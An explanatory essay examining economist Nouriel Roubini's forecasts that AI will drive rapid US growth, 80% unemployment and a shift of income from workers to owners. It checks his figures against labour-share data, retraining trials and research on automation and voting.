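# Nouriel Roubini on AI, inequality and universal basic income

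## Roubini's forecast of fast growth and mass unemployment

The economist Nouriel Roubini argues that artificial intelligence will make the US economy grow several times faster than it does now and leave most people without work. He expects the gains to go to the owners of the machines. He thinks governments will then have to share out those gains through public stakes in technology firms, a universal basic income (UBI), or both. A UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement.

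Roubini earned his doctorate at Harvard and worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers and the US Treasury between 1998 and 2000. In the mid-2000s he warned of a housing crash, but Wall Street dismissed the warning. The financial crisis of 2008 made him famous and earned him the nickname "Dr. Doom", although Fortune (2022) reported that he would prefer "Dr. Realist". He is professor emeritus at New York University's Stern School of Business, runs the consultancy Roubini Macro Associates and works as a strategist for the asset manager Hudson Bay Capital. His 2022 book *MegaThreats* described ten dangerous trends, including debt, climate change, pandemics and AI.

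The forecast's two main terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and technological unemployment. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across cognitive work. Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace labour faster than new uses for labour appear. John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase in 1930 and expected the condition to be temporary, but Roubini thinks that this time it will be permanent.

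### The growth path

Roubini gave his full growth forecast on Bloomberg Television in July 2026. *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (Jason Ma, 2026) reports that he expects annual growth to rise from about 2% to 4% by the end of the decade, 6% by 2040 and 10% by 2050. As part of the same forecast, he said in an earlier television interview that once growth reaches 10%, "unemployment is going to be 80%". Dailymotion carries that interview with a transcript. It dates from about February 2026 and is probably the one that Bloomberg Television broadcast on 18 February.

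If growth climbs evenly between his dates, the economy expands as follows.

| Year | Annual growth on Roubini's path | Size of the economy (2026 = 1) | Size at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 4% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2040 | 6% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Roubini regards the forecast as good news because an economy four times as large would have a great deal to redistribute. But about 70% of the extra output would come in the 2040s, and nearly all of the difference from ordinary growth depends on what happens after 2030. He also overstated the speed in the February interview by speaking of output "doubling every five years". At 10% growth a year, output doubles in about 7.3 years, and doubling in five would take growth of nearly 15%.

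For the first step, to 4%, Roubini has published a calculation. It appears in a paper he wrote for investors, Hudson Bay Capital's *Tech Trumps Tariffs* (2025), and it is a sum of four items:

- growth in the supply of labour, 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points a year;
- ordinary productivity growth, 1.4 points;
- extra productivity from AI, 1 point, the middle of a range of 0.5 to 1.5 that he draws from the OECD, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and others;
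- the construction of data centres, 0.6 to 0.7 points.

Each item is defensible, but the total of 3.8% to 4% is generous. The first two items alone add up to 2.2% or 2.3%, while the Congressional Budget Office estimate he quotes for potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating, is 1.8%. Roubini describes the data-centre item as temporary, and without it the total falls to about 3.3%.

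Some recent data support Roubini's forecast of fast growth. US productivity grew by about 0.8% a year from 2010 to 2018 and has grown by about 1.9% a year since 2019, including roughly 2.3% in 2024. AI can explain only part of that acceleration, because productivity growth picked up before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

There is little published support for the forecast beyond 2030. The Hudson Bay Capital paper mentions growth of 6% by 2040 and "higher by 2050" in a single sentence about "optimistic scenarios". It contains neither the 10% nor the 80% figure and has no model of employment. Roubini offered no such model in his 2026 interviews, and said in February, "That's my bet." The calculation for 2030 can't simply be extended to 2050, because it relies on a growing supply of labour. In an economy where four-fifths of people have no work, labour's contribution to growth would be sharply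 negative. Machines would have to offset that loss and still raise total growth to 10%.

Other forecasters expect much slower growth than Roubini does, even in the near term. Roytburg and Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini breaks with the crowd on the AI bubble*, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that potential growth will reach 2.3% in the early 2030s. At that rate the economy of 2050 would be 1.7 times its present size. The comparison is not quite fair to Roubini, since such estimates mostly cover what generative AI adds to productivity within a few years, and his later figures assume AGI. He says that technologists find even his 4% too low. Still, the studies he relies on project that AI will add about one percentage point to annual growth, and a rise from 2% to 10% requires eight.

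### What 80% unemployment would mean

Roubini's figure of 80% unemployment makes sense only as the share of people without work, because official statistics could hardly show a rate that high. The US government counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Suppose 20 out of 100 people of working age have jobs. If the other 80 all keep looking, the official rate is 80%. If 70 of them stop looking, only 10 count as unemployed, in a labour force of 30, and the rate is 33%. In a world where machines do nearly everything, most people would presumably stop looking.

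Even then, it is unclear whether his 80% is a share of all adults or only of those who want to work. About two in five American adults already have no job, mostly because they are retired, studying or looking after a family. A rise from 40% to 80% of all adults would be an upheaval, but a smaller one than a rise from 4% to 80% of those who want to work. Asia Times reported a third version, in which he predicted job losses as high as 80% "in many sectors", so other sectors could still hire people.

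About 96 of every 100 people in the labour force now have work. If the forecast is taken literally and applied to the whole labour force, 20 of every 100 will have work in 2050, and output will be four times as large. Each remaining worker would then account for about nineteen times as much output as a worker does today. Human labour would be a minor input to production, so the forecast depends on machines being able to replace people almost everywhere.

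Roubini expects employment to follow "an inverted kind of a J-curve", rising for a while and then falling far below where it began. It rises at first because companies have to build data centres, and their spending spreads to the rest of an economy that is already at full employment. "So for a few years, we're going to be actually okay," he said in the February interview, though he acknowledged that first jobs for college graduates were already scarce. He expects permanent technological unemployment to follow once machines can do the work that the boom created.

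The date of that turn is unclear because he has given two dates for AGI. His website's account of his 2025 forecast, *Reaffirms American Exceptionalism Will Continue* (2025), says AGI will arrive "by 2030 or earlier". In *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks from Trump to Geopolitics*, a Bloomberg article of January 2026, he said that the AI companies themselves put it three to five years away. A month later he tied AGI to 2050 and growth of 10%. The dates could both hold if AGI comes early and robots, factories and firms take two decades to catch up. That is a reasonable reading, but he has not explicitly said it.

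### From "Dr. Doom" to "Dr. Boom"

In *The AI Threat*, adapted from the bleak AI chapter of *MegaThreats*, Roubini warned that a tiny elite might win while everybody else lost their jobs, incomes and dignity. "This revolution looks terminal," he wrote, and he foresaw no happy future in which new jobs replace the old ones. He was still pessimistic as late as January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Wealth Advisor's *Humanoid Robots May Upend Economy, Warns Nouriel "Dr. Doom" Roubini*, he called humanoid robots "terrifying" and expected them to begin replacing factory and construction workers within "literally year or two".

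Benzinga reported that by April 2025 Roubini was telling audiences he had gone from "Dr. Doom to Dr. Boom", and was forecasting growth of 4% by the end of this decade and perhaps 6% by the end of the next. His slogan was "tech trumps tariffs". He estimated that technology would add about two percentage points to annual growth, while tariffs, limits on migration and similar policies would subtract about half a point. At a forum in Hong Kong in 2026 he spoke of a "Cambrian explosion" of new technologies. Sylvia Ma, in *US, China seen as top AI beneficiaries in new growth forecast*, reported the 10% figure from that speech as optimistic.

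In November 2026 the headlines about Roubini turned pessimistic, although he was repeating the 10% and 80% figures he had given in February, in the interview he opened by calling himself Dr. Boom. BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) reported that he had told Bloomberg unemployment could reach 80% by 2050, and called this "a significant shift" from his optimism of the past year. Eastmoney's *AI未来将美国失业率推升至80%* (2026), a Chinese report of the same remarks, also presented them as a gloomy new prediction. If anything, his wording had become milder. In BigGo Finance's account he called 80% "possible", whereas in February he had said it was going to happen.

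Roubini gave more weight to growth in 2025 than he had in 2022. Asked in February what had become of Dr. Doom, he answered that the book had always contained a "utopian" branch, which depended on breakthroughs in AI, fusion and quantum computing, and that those breakthroughs had since happened. This is partly right, since the essay does allow that the economic pie "might become huge" for the owners of machines and for people with rare skills. But in the essay falling demand cuts that growth short, while in the later interviews growth makes the losses bearable.

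Roubini's view of jobs hardly changed. In 2022 he was already writing of a time when technological unemployment would "make most workers irrelevant", and he later put the share at 80%. The exception is the paper for investors, in which he mentioned persistent technological unemployment only "for some workers". Three months separate that phrase from the 80% figure he gave on television, and he has not explained the difference.

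### What the labour market shows so far

US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, close to a historic low. Professional and business services, which includes lawyers, consultants and researchers, added 70,000 jobs in the latest monthly report, compared with an average of 15,000 a month, according to BigGo Finance. One would expect AI to affect these white-collar jobs first. The two-year period in the Davos prediction about robots on building sites is nearly over, with no visible effect on overall unemployment.

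However, about 20% of the layoff announcements that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted in 2026 cited AI as a factor. That is a large share for a reason few employers would have given a few years ago, but it is weak evidence of displacement. Employers choose which reasons to give, and investors may react better to AI as an explanation than to an admission of overhiring. The 20% was also a share of a small total, since layoffs in October were at their lowest in three years.

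Earlier warnings are also a reason for some caution. In *The AI Threat*, Roubini relied on a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford judged 47% of American jobs highly vulnerable to computers. Thirteen years later, nothing close to that share of jobs has disappeared. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could in principle take over, which is a poor guide to how many people employers will dismiss. Roubini's essay also cites a measured effect, which is much smaller. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 0.2%.

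Economists who doubt the forecast often appeal to the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same can happen to labour. If AI halves the hours of work in a legal contract, and the lower price leads clients to order three times as many contracts, lawyers' total work rises by 50%. If clients order only 50% more contracts, it falls by 25%. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which varies by service. Roubini's essay includes a well-known case from the economist David Autor, in which cash machines reduced the number of tellers a bank branch needed and banks responded by opening more branches.

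Roubini answers that earlier machines replaced muscle and people moved on to work that needed brains, but AI replaces brains too, so algorithms can also fill the new jobs. This answer is weak if AI is only a tool, because more demand for contracts still means more demand for lawyers as long as a lawyer has to do part of each one. The answer is strong for full AGI combined with capable, cheap robots, because once a contract needs no human hours, additional contracts will employ no one unless clients insist on having a person do the work.

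The October figures do not show which outcome is coming, because low unemployment during an investment boom is both what the sceptics expect and the first stage of the inverted J-curve. Roubini has taken both weak and strong job markets as support for his view. In the Hudson Bay Capital paper he read a period of weak hiring as evidence that AI was already replacing labour, and in February he read full employment as evidence of the boom that comes first. The sceptics would find it much harder to explain a fall in the share of people with jobs while investment and output were still rising fast, and Roubini would have as much trouble explaining potential growth still near 2% in 2030.

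## How AI moves income from workers to owners, and the limits of retraining

A country's income splits into the labour share, which workers receive as pay and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. Roubini argues that AI will shrink the labour share and leave most of what remains to a small group of highly skilled people. Roubini (2014) set out the mechanism years before ChatGPT in *Where Will All the Workers Go?*, which described three biases in recent technology: it was capital-intensive, skill-intensive and labour-saving. *The AI Threat* applied the same description to AI.

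### Who gains and who loses

Technology is capital-intensive when production needs more machinery, software or computing power for each worker. This favours people who already own these assets or have savings to invest in them. It is skill-intensive when it raises the value of trained workers more than that of untrained ones, and labour-saving when the same output takes fewer hours of work. In 2014 Roubini expected unskilled and semi-skilled workers to lose work to this technology, starting in factories. He imagined a factory with 1,000 robots and one worker to run them. The owner of the robots would receive most of the income, the remaining worker would need technical training, and everyone else would have to look for work elsewhere.

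In the full column, also published by Social Europe as *Will Technology Destroy Jobs?*, he added that "winner-take-all effects" increase inequality. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the best product can supply a whole market while the second-best earns little. AI may be unusually prone to this. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) points out that large AI companies benefit from more data and computing power, and can use their own models to develop the next ones. But Barr also considers the opposite case, in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity and spreads the gains widely among its customers.

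The group Roubini expects to benefit has become smaller over time. In 2014 a good technical education seemed enough to join it. By 2022 he was writing that AI would enrich those who own the machines or are in the top 5% in skills, while low- and even medium-skilled workers, in offices as well as factories, would eventually lose wages and jobs. In November 2026 he named technology insiders and companies that deploy AI as the winners, according to BigGo Finance.

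The skill bias fits poorly with his forecast of AGI, because AGI would make even the skills of the top 5% plentiful. Highly skilled people might do very well until AGI arrives, but after that their advantage would depend mostly on what they own.

Even with today's AI, it is unclear whether the most skilled workers gain the most. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and those who had done worst alone improved most. But 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less. AI could therefore narrow the gaps among professionals while widening the gap between them and everyone else.

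### When a smaller share means lower wages

Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so enough growth can keep wages from falling when the labour share does. If an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, and the labour share then drops to 20%, output would have to triple to 300 to keep total wages at 60.

| Output | Labour share | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
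| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |

Total wages fall by a third if output doubles, stay the same if it triples, and rise by a third if it quadruples. In that last case, however, owners' income grows eightfold.

Roubini's argument depends heavily on how soon the labour share falls. On his growth path, the economy is four times its present size in 2050 but only 1.8 times in 2040. If the labour share reached 20% by 2040, total wages would equal 36% of today's output, which is 40% below their present level. Workers could be worse off for more than a decade before growth made up the loss.

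Total wages also don't show how pay is divided. Suppose they rise from 60 to 80, but the number of people with jobs falls from 96 in every 100 to 20, as in his 80% forecast. Average pay per worker would be more than six times as high, but that average would leave out the 80 people who earn no wages. The loss of work would cause inequality between workers and non-workers even though total wages had risen.

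### Meta and Ford

Roubini compares Meta with Ford in late 2021 to show how few people share in the success of technology companies. Meta was worth $942 billion and had roughly 60,000 employees, while Ford was worth $77 billion and had 186,000. Market value per worker was about $15.7 million at Meta and $0.4 million at Ford, a ratio of 38 to 1.

Market value per worker does not measure how a company divides its income between workers and owners. Market value is what investors will pay today for the profits they expect in all future years. The labour share is the share of the value a company adds in one year that goes to its workers. Suppose two firms each add $6 million of value a year and pay half of it to workers. One has 10 employees on $300,000 and the other has 60 on $50,000. If investors expect the smaller firm to grow fast, they might value it at 30 times its yearly profit and the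 larger firm at 10 times. Market value per worker is then $9 million at the smaller firm and $0.5 million at the larger, although both have a labour share of 50%.

Meta's history shows how unstable the measure is. By November 2022 its market value had fallen below $250 billion while its workforce had grown to about 87,000, so value per worker had dropped below $3 million. This drop is not evidence that Meta's workers had gained a large share of its income at shareholders' expense.

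Sales per worker are a better guide to how many people a company needs. Meta had revenue of about $118 billion in 2021 and Ford about $136 billion. Using Roubini's staff figures, that is roughly $2 million per worker at Meta and $0.7 million at Ford. The true gap is somewhat larger, because Ford spends much of its revenue on parts that other companies' workers make. Roubini is right that technology giants employ few people for their size, but 38 to 1 greatly exaggerates the difference.

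### The fall in the labour share

National data support his mechanism better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that the bureau's figure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Corporate profits rose by 9% in that quarter. A broader measure, which covers the whole economy but excludes self-employed earnings, has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

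If the labour share falls from 63.9% to 52.8%, output must grow by about 21% to keep total wages level. The US economy has grown by far more than that since 2000, so total pay has risen even as labour's share has shrunk.

Over the past year, however, growth has not protected workers' hourly pay. After inflation, pay fell by 0.1% in the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, even though productivity had grown by 2.8% in the year to the first quarter (Quartz, 2026). Inflation explains much of the weakness in pay. In the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% before inflation but fell at a rate of 3.1% after it, which implies that consumer prices were rising at nearly 6% a year. Inflation can also reduce the labour share for a while, since companies can often raise prices faster than wages.

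Workers' share of what they produce appears to have fallen further in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labour costs, the amount companies pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. This would reduce workers' share unless companies cut their prices at least as fast.

AI can't have caused most of the long decline in labour's share of income, because the decline began about two decades before ChatGPT. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr dated its start to 2001, after half a century between 60% and 65%. He said part of the fall comes from changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. He gave three explanations from research: technology that reduces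 demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds globalisation. Only the first of Barr's explanations is Roubini's labour-saving bias, although the second fits his winner-take-all markets.

AI more plausibly explains the past year's steep fall, but the cause may be investment in AI more than its use. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory or office building of the same cost, so demand for labour falls even if AI replaces nobody. Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly, and perhaps to fall, but thinks mass unemployment is unlikely. In the first stage of Roubini's inverted J-curve, by contrast, building data centres raises employment. Both effects could occur, since construction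 creates jobs at the sites while higher borrowing costs destroy jobs elsewhere.

### Who owns the shares

A shift from wages to profits would matter less if everyone owned a similar number of shares. In Social Europe's *The Main Street manifesto* (2020), Roubini wrote that the richest 10% of Americans owned 84% of all stocks and the bottom 75% owned none.

The first of those figures has changed little. EconoTimes reports that in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, households between the middle and the top tenth of the wealth distribution held 17% of publicly traded stocks. The top tenth and the bottom half together held the other 83%. Nearly all of that must belong to the top tenth, since the bottom half holds only about 2% of all wealth.

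His claim about the bottom 75% is wrong if one counts shares held through retirement accounts, since more than half of US families owned some stock in 2019. But most of them own so little that the correction hardly affects his argument. If ten percentage points of national income moved from wages to profits and reached households in proportion to their shareholdings, the top tenth would receive about eight of those points.

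Wealth as a whole is also very unequal. The top tenth holds nearly three-quarters of it according to the 2025 survey, and 59% according to the figure Barr gave in July from another Federal Reserve data set. The bottom half holds less than 3% in both. The bottom half matters most to Roubini's argument, because a household with almost no wealth has no other income to rely on when its wages fall.

### Robots, AGI and the quality of jobs

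Acemoglu and Restrepo's research is the main empirical evidence in *The AI Threat* that machines reduce pay as well as employment. They compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 to 2007 to find out whether areas whose industries adopted more robots did worse. Roubini reports that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced employment by 0.2% and wages by 0.5%. The 2020 published version, *Robots and Jobs*, gives a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of the population with jobs, and of 0.42% in wages. Roubini therefore slightly overstates the fall in wages. He also slightly understates the loss of jobs, because a drop of 0.2 points from a share of around 60% is a loss of about 0.3% of jobs.

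Roubini concedes that the numbers sound trivial, but asks how society can progress if automation reverses the upward trend in jobs and incomes. The study compares areas with many new robots to areas with few, so it does not show a reversal. Wages may have risen in both, but more slowly in areas with more new robots. The country added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Industrial robots are also a poor proxy for AI, since they do a narrow range of physical tasks.

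Economic theory offers a stronger case for a collapse in the labour share. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo models an economy in which enough computing power can do all economically valuable work. Machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, while people may keep some less essential ones. Pay then moves towards the cost of the computing power needed for the same job, because employers won't pay a person much more than that. The labour share approaches zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

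Wages need not approach zero in this model. They settle at a level that depends on how much computing it takes to reproduce a person's work, while output keeps growing. People can still find work at that wage. The model therefore supports Roubini's claim that income will shift from workers to owners, but it gives no reason to expect 80% unemployment unless the wage is so low that most people would rather not work, or is below the legal minimum.

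Roubini quotes David Autor as saying that the problem is "the quality and accessibility" of jobs. Autor doubts that their number is the right thing to worry about, and expects plenty of work both for highly skilled people, such as neurosurgeons, and for low-paid workers, such as health care aides. The jobs most at risk are in the middle, and consist of well-defined procedures that a machine can follow. Someone who loses a job in an accounts department may find work as an aide, but at much lower pay.

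Roubini partly accepts this when he writes, "There will be jobs for people, but who will want them?" The present labour market, with low unemployment and a record-low labour share, fits Autor's account better than a forecast of mass unemployment. But neither Autor's account nor the Jevons paradox is very reassuring if AGI and capable robots can do nearly all work.

### Retraining

In 2014 Roubini wrote that spreading the gains from technology would require "a major educational component", because workers needed skills to take part in a digital economy. But he also thought that education might not be enough and that displaced workers might need permanent income support. NYU Stern's *Prof. Nouriel Roubini's op-ed on technology's impact on jobs is highlighted* quotes The Washington Post as noting these doubts.

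By 2022 education had become a minor part of his answer. It "might salvage some incomes", he wrote, but was "no panacea". One reason is that a modest improvement in skills used to lead to a better job, but many entry-level jobs now demand an advanced degree, so training short of that makes little difference. He also doubts that everyone has the talent or inclination to program computers, improve AI, write successful novels or start companies. And when AI takes over skilled work, the skills people spent years acquiring lose value because employers no longer need them.

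Programming is already an example of this last problem. Roubini listed it among the skills that only some people could acquire, and four years later Barr expected AI to replace people whose only job was to write basic code. Barr still puts education first among the factors that will decide how AI affects inequality. He relies on *The Race Between Education and Technology*, in which the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe how mass high-school education helped Americans move out of farming, and how universities later supplied the experts that new industries needed. He recommends training throughout working life, and judgement and curiosity as well as technical skills. This history is encouraging as long as machines leave educated people something valuable to do, but AGI might not, since by definition it would also have judgement.

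Randomised trials of US job training give some support to Roubini's pessimism. The National JTPA Study of the late 1980s randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites to either a federal training programme or a control group. Over the next 30 months, the offer of a place raised earnings by about 10% for women and 5% for men, with no reliable gain for people under 22. A later evaluation of programmes under the Workforce Investment Act covered about 35,000 people in 28 areas. After 30 months, people with access to training money earned no more than those who had received only career counselling and help finding a job. Many people without the money found training elsewhere, which makes this result weaker evidence against training.

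Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs in growing industries have done much better. Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%, a large gain for a low-paid worker. But these programmes screen applicants for ability and motivation, so the results are consistent with Roubini's view that retraining won't suit everyone.

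None of these trials can show what retraining would achieve if jobs were disappearing across the economy, because they compare people who were offered training with people who were not. If a trained applicant takes a job that an untrained one would otherwise have had, the trial records a gain even though no more people are in work. That matters little when employers are short of skilled staff, but in the shrinking job market that Roubini expects, much of what trained workers gain could be lost by others looking for the same jobs.

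## Why he thinks such inequality cannot last

In the February interview, the host asked Roubini whether mass job losses would bring a political backlash. He replied that governments would have to tax the winners and share out the money, for two reasons. If they don't, "there is a revolution, as long as there is democracy". There would also be too little demand for what the machines produce, because "a rich person cannot eat more than three times a day". These reasons are independent, since people might revolt during a boom or quietly accept an economy with too few customers.

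### Too little demand

Economists call this kind of shortage underconsumption. It arises when income moves from people who spend most of it to people who save much of it. If $100 moves from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $40, consumption falls by $50. Unless investment, exports or government spending rises to make up the difference, firms sell $50 less and cut jobs, which reduces spending further.

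Roubini has made this argument since 2011. In *Is Capitalism Doomed?*, an August 2011 column for Project Syndicate, he warned that most advanced economies were close to a second recession. He wrote that Karl Marx seemed to be right that moving income from labour to capital could lead capitalism to destroy itself. In a version quoted by Time, he called Marx only "partly right", because Marx's view that socialism would be better had proved wrong.

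*The Instability of Inequality*, which Project Syndicate published that October, explained that one firm's wage bill is the income of other firms' customers, so cutting it can make sense for one firm but does harm when all firms do it. Roubini wrote that the shortage had taken decades to appear because American and British households had borrowed to keep up their spending, and European governments had borrowed to pay for public services, until neither could carry the debt.

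By the end of 2014 he was blaming technology for the same shift from spenders to savers. In *The AI Threat* he called his view "neo-Marxian" and retold a story in which Henry Ford asks the union leader Walter Reuther how robots will pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. He admitted that there is no evidence for the story.

Marx's work offers uncertain support for this argument. When The Real News Network discussed the August column in 2011, its interviewer objected that the distribution of income was not Marx's main point. In the second volume of *Capital*, Marx rejected the idea that too little consumption causes crises, noting that wages tend to rise just before one. But the third volume blames crises on the poverty of the masses. Equitable Growth's *Over at the New York Times Room for Debate* (2014) points out that Marx wrongly thought investment in machines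 made workers less valuable to employers, when in his day it made them more valuable. The post leaves open whether machines will make workers less valuable in the future, as Roubini's forecast implies.

### Investment and interest rates

The main objection to the underconsumption argument is that investment can replace the lost consumption, since fast growth needs a lot of investment. Suppose an economy's buildings, machines and software are worth three times its annual output, and 5% of them wear out each year. Replacing them takes 15% of output. If the economy grows by 2% a year, this stock must also grow by 2%, which takes another 6% of output. The total of 21% is close to what the United States invests now. At 10% growth, the total would be 45%.

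The table compares these needs with what people would save if workers spent 90% of their income and owners 40%.

| Labour share | Growth | Saving (share of output) | Investment needed | Gap for exports or government to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 20% | 2% | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that demand fails when the labour share collapses and growth stays slow. Roubini predicts fast growth, which would absorb most of what the owners save.

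His forecast also assumes that somebody buys the output, since firms would not expand by 10% a year without customers. Roubini could reply that redistribution will supply the customers. The forecast would then be consistent, but because it would assume redistribution, he could not use it to show that redistribution will happen.

If people still want to save more than firms want to invest, a central bank can help close the gap by lowering interest rates, which encourages firms to build and households to buy homes. The Federal Reserve had little room to do this in 2011, because it had already cut its main rate almost to zero. But Roubini expects higher rates in an AI boom. He said in the February interview that growth of 3% or 4% would require interest rates of at least 3% after inflation, or about 4% before it. The Federal Reserve would then have plenty of room to cut.

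Events since 2011 give his argument mixed support. The eurozone fell back into recession, but the United States did not, and it now has low unemployment even with a record-low labour share. But the federal government has been borrowing about 6% of GDP a year, which fills part of any gap in demand. Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found in *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020) that the top 1% of Americans have saved far more since the 1980s, and that this money financed borrowing by other households and the government instead of extra investment. This fits Roubini's account of how debt hid the shortage of demand.

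His argument is most convincing if jobs disappear suddenly, because households cut their spending within weeks of losing a salary, while new factories and data centres take years to build. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, has published a fictional scenario in which AI reduces white-collar incomes in 2027 and lenders begin to doubt the $13 trillion of mortgages that depend on those incomes. Although the scenario is not evidence, banks do lend on the assumption that well-paid people will keep their jobs.

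Underconsumption is also a weaker reason for owners to accept redistribution than the story about Ford suggests. Suppose the government takes $100 from owners and gives it to workers in a deep slump. Consumption rises by $50 at first, and output rises by about $167 in total as each sale becomes income and leads to more spending. If owners receive 40% of that, they get back $67 and are still $33 worse off. Outside a slump, they would recover even less. Roubini therefore needs the threat of revolt to explain why owners would agree to pay.

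### From the protests of 2011 to the precariat

*The Instability of Inequality* opened with the protests of 2011, which included the Arab Spring, riots in London, marches over housing costs in Israel and Occupy Wall Street. Roubini thought they all expressed anxiety about the growing power of elites, and warned that the protests would become more severe unless governments dealt with inequality. As a precedent he cited the European upper classes who had accepted workers' rights and a welfare state to avoid revolution. In Germany, for example, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s while banning socialist organisations.

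In that column, Roubini attributed inequality not only to technology but also to the entry of 2.3 billion Chinese and Indians into the global labour force, winner-take-all markets, less progressive taxes and the early stages of rapid growth in poor countries. He blamed corruption and lobbying, too, for the anger.

*The great backlash against globalisation* (Roubini, 2014) attributed the backlash to the weak recovery from the financial crisis, rising inequality and a political system that seemed to serve the few. Voters were blaming foreign goods and foreign workers, and Roubini compared the danger to the 1930s, when the Depression brought authoritarian governments to power. He warned that Britain might leave the European Union, two years before it voted to do so.

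In *The Backlash Against Globalization Is Real and Growing*, written after that vote, Roubini (2016) attributed the anger to trade, offshoring, migration and market-oriented policies as well as technological change. But he expected the anger to remain under control because the losers were still a minority in most rich countries and even they benefited from cheaper goods. He called a victory for Donald Trump "highly doubtful" and thought extensive welfare systems were helping mainstream parties in continental Europe stay in power.

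Trump won four months later. The far-right Alternative for Germany, which had no seats in the national parliament in 2016, took 20.8% of the vote in 2025. Germany has one of the world's more generous welfare states, so compensation is evidently not enough to contain a backlash.

In *The Main Street manifesto* (2020), Roubini identified the angry as the "precariat", the economist Guy Standing's word for workers in insecure, short-term or gig jobs with few benefits. He called the precariat today's version of Marx's proletariat and said it had grown after 2008, when companies replaced regular jobs with part-time, freelance and contract work. He again listed automation as one of several causes of inequality, along with globalisation, migration, weaker unions, winner-take-all markets and racial discrimination. By 2022 he was describing a "new precariat" of educated and semi-skilled people who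 lose their careers to AI.

*The Main Street manifesto* appeared during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Roubini saw those protests as an economic revolt too, writing, "The new proletariat—the precariat—is now revolting." Yet the version of the column published by Social Europe describes this class as deeply divided. One part is less-educated, religious white people in small towns, who voted for Trump in 2016. Another is secular graduates in cities, who support left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders. The two groups have similar economic complaints but vote for opposite parties, which makes a joint revolution unlikely.

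### Whether anger leads to redistribution

Trump's first term is Roubini's own best example of anger that did not lead to redistribution. In *Populist Plutocracy and the Future of America*, Roubini (2017) called Trump a "pluto-populist" who had won working-class votes and then governed for the rich. The attempted repeal of Barack Obama's health care law would have left 24 million people without cover, many of them Trump voters. One explanation Roubini considered is that these voters put nationalism, religion and dislike of coastal elites ahead of their own finances.

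In *Populist plutocracy*, Roubini also predicts that if boasting failed to satisfy his supporters, Trump might take action against China and other trading partners, restrict immigration more harshly or start a conflict abroad. Large tariffs on Chinese goods followed in 2018. Trump's policies continued to favor the rich after he returned to office. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2025 tax and spending law would cost the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year and give the richest tenth about $13,600.

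Research on industrial robots also finds that automation has moved votes to the right. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labour markets across the United States and found that support for Trump was higher where industries had adopted more robots, even after accounting for exposure to trade and offshoring. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the 2016 election. Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

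A comparison of places can't show whether the people who lost work were the ones who changed their votes. In a 2021 study, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because someone replaced by a robot may now work in a shop. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants and other known influences.

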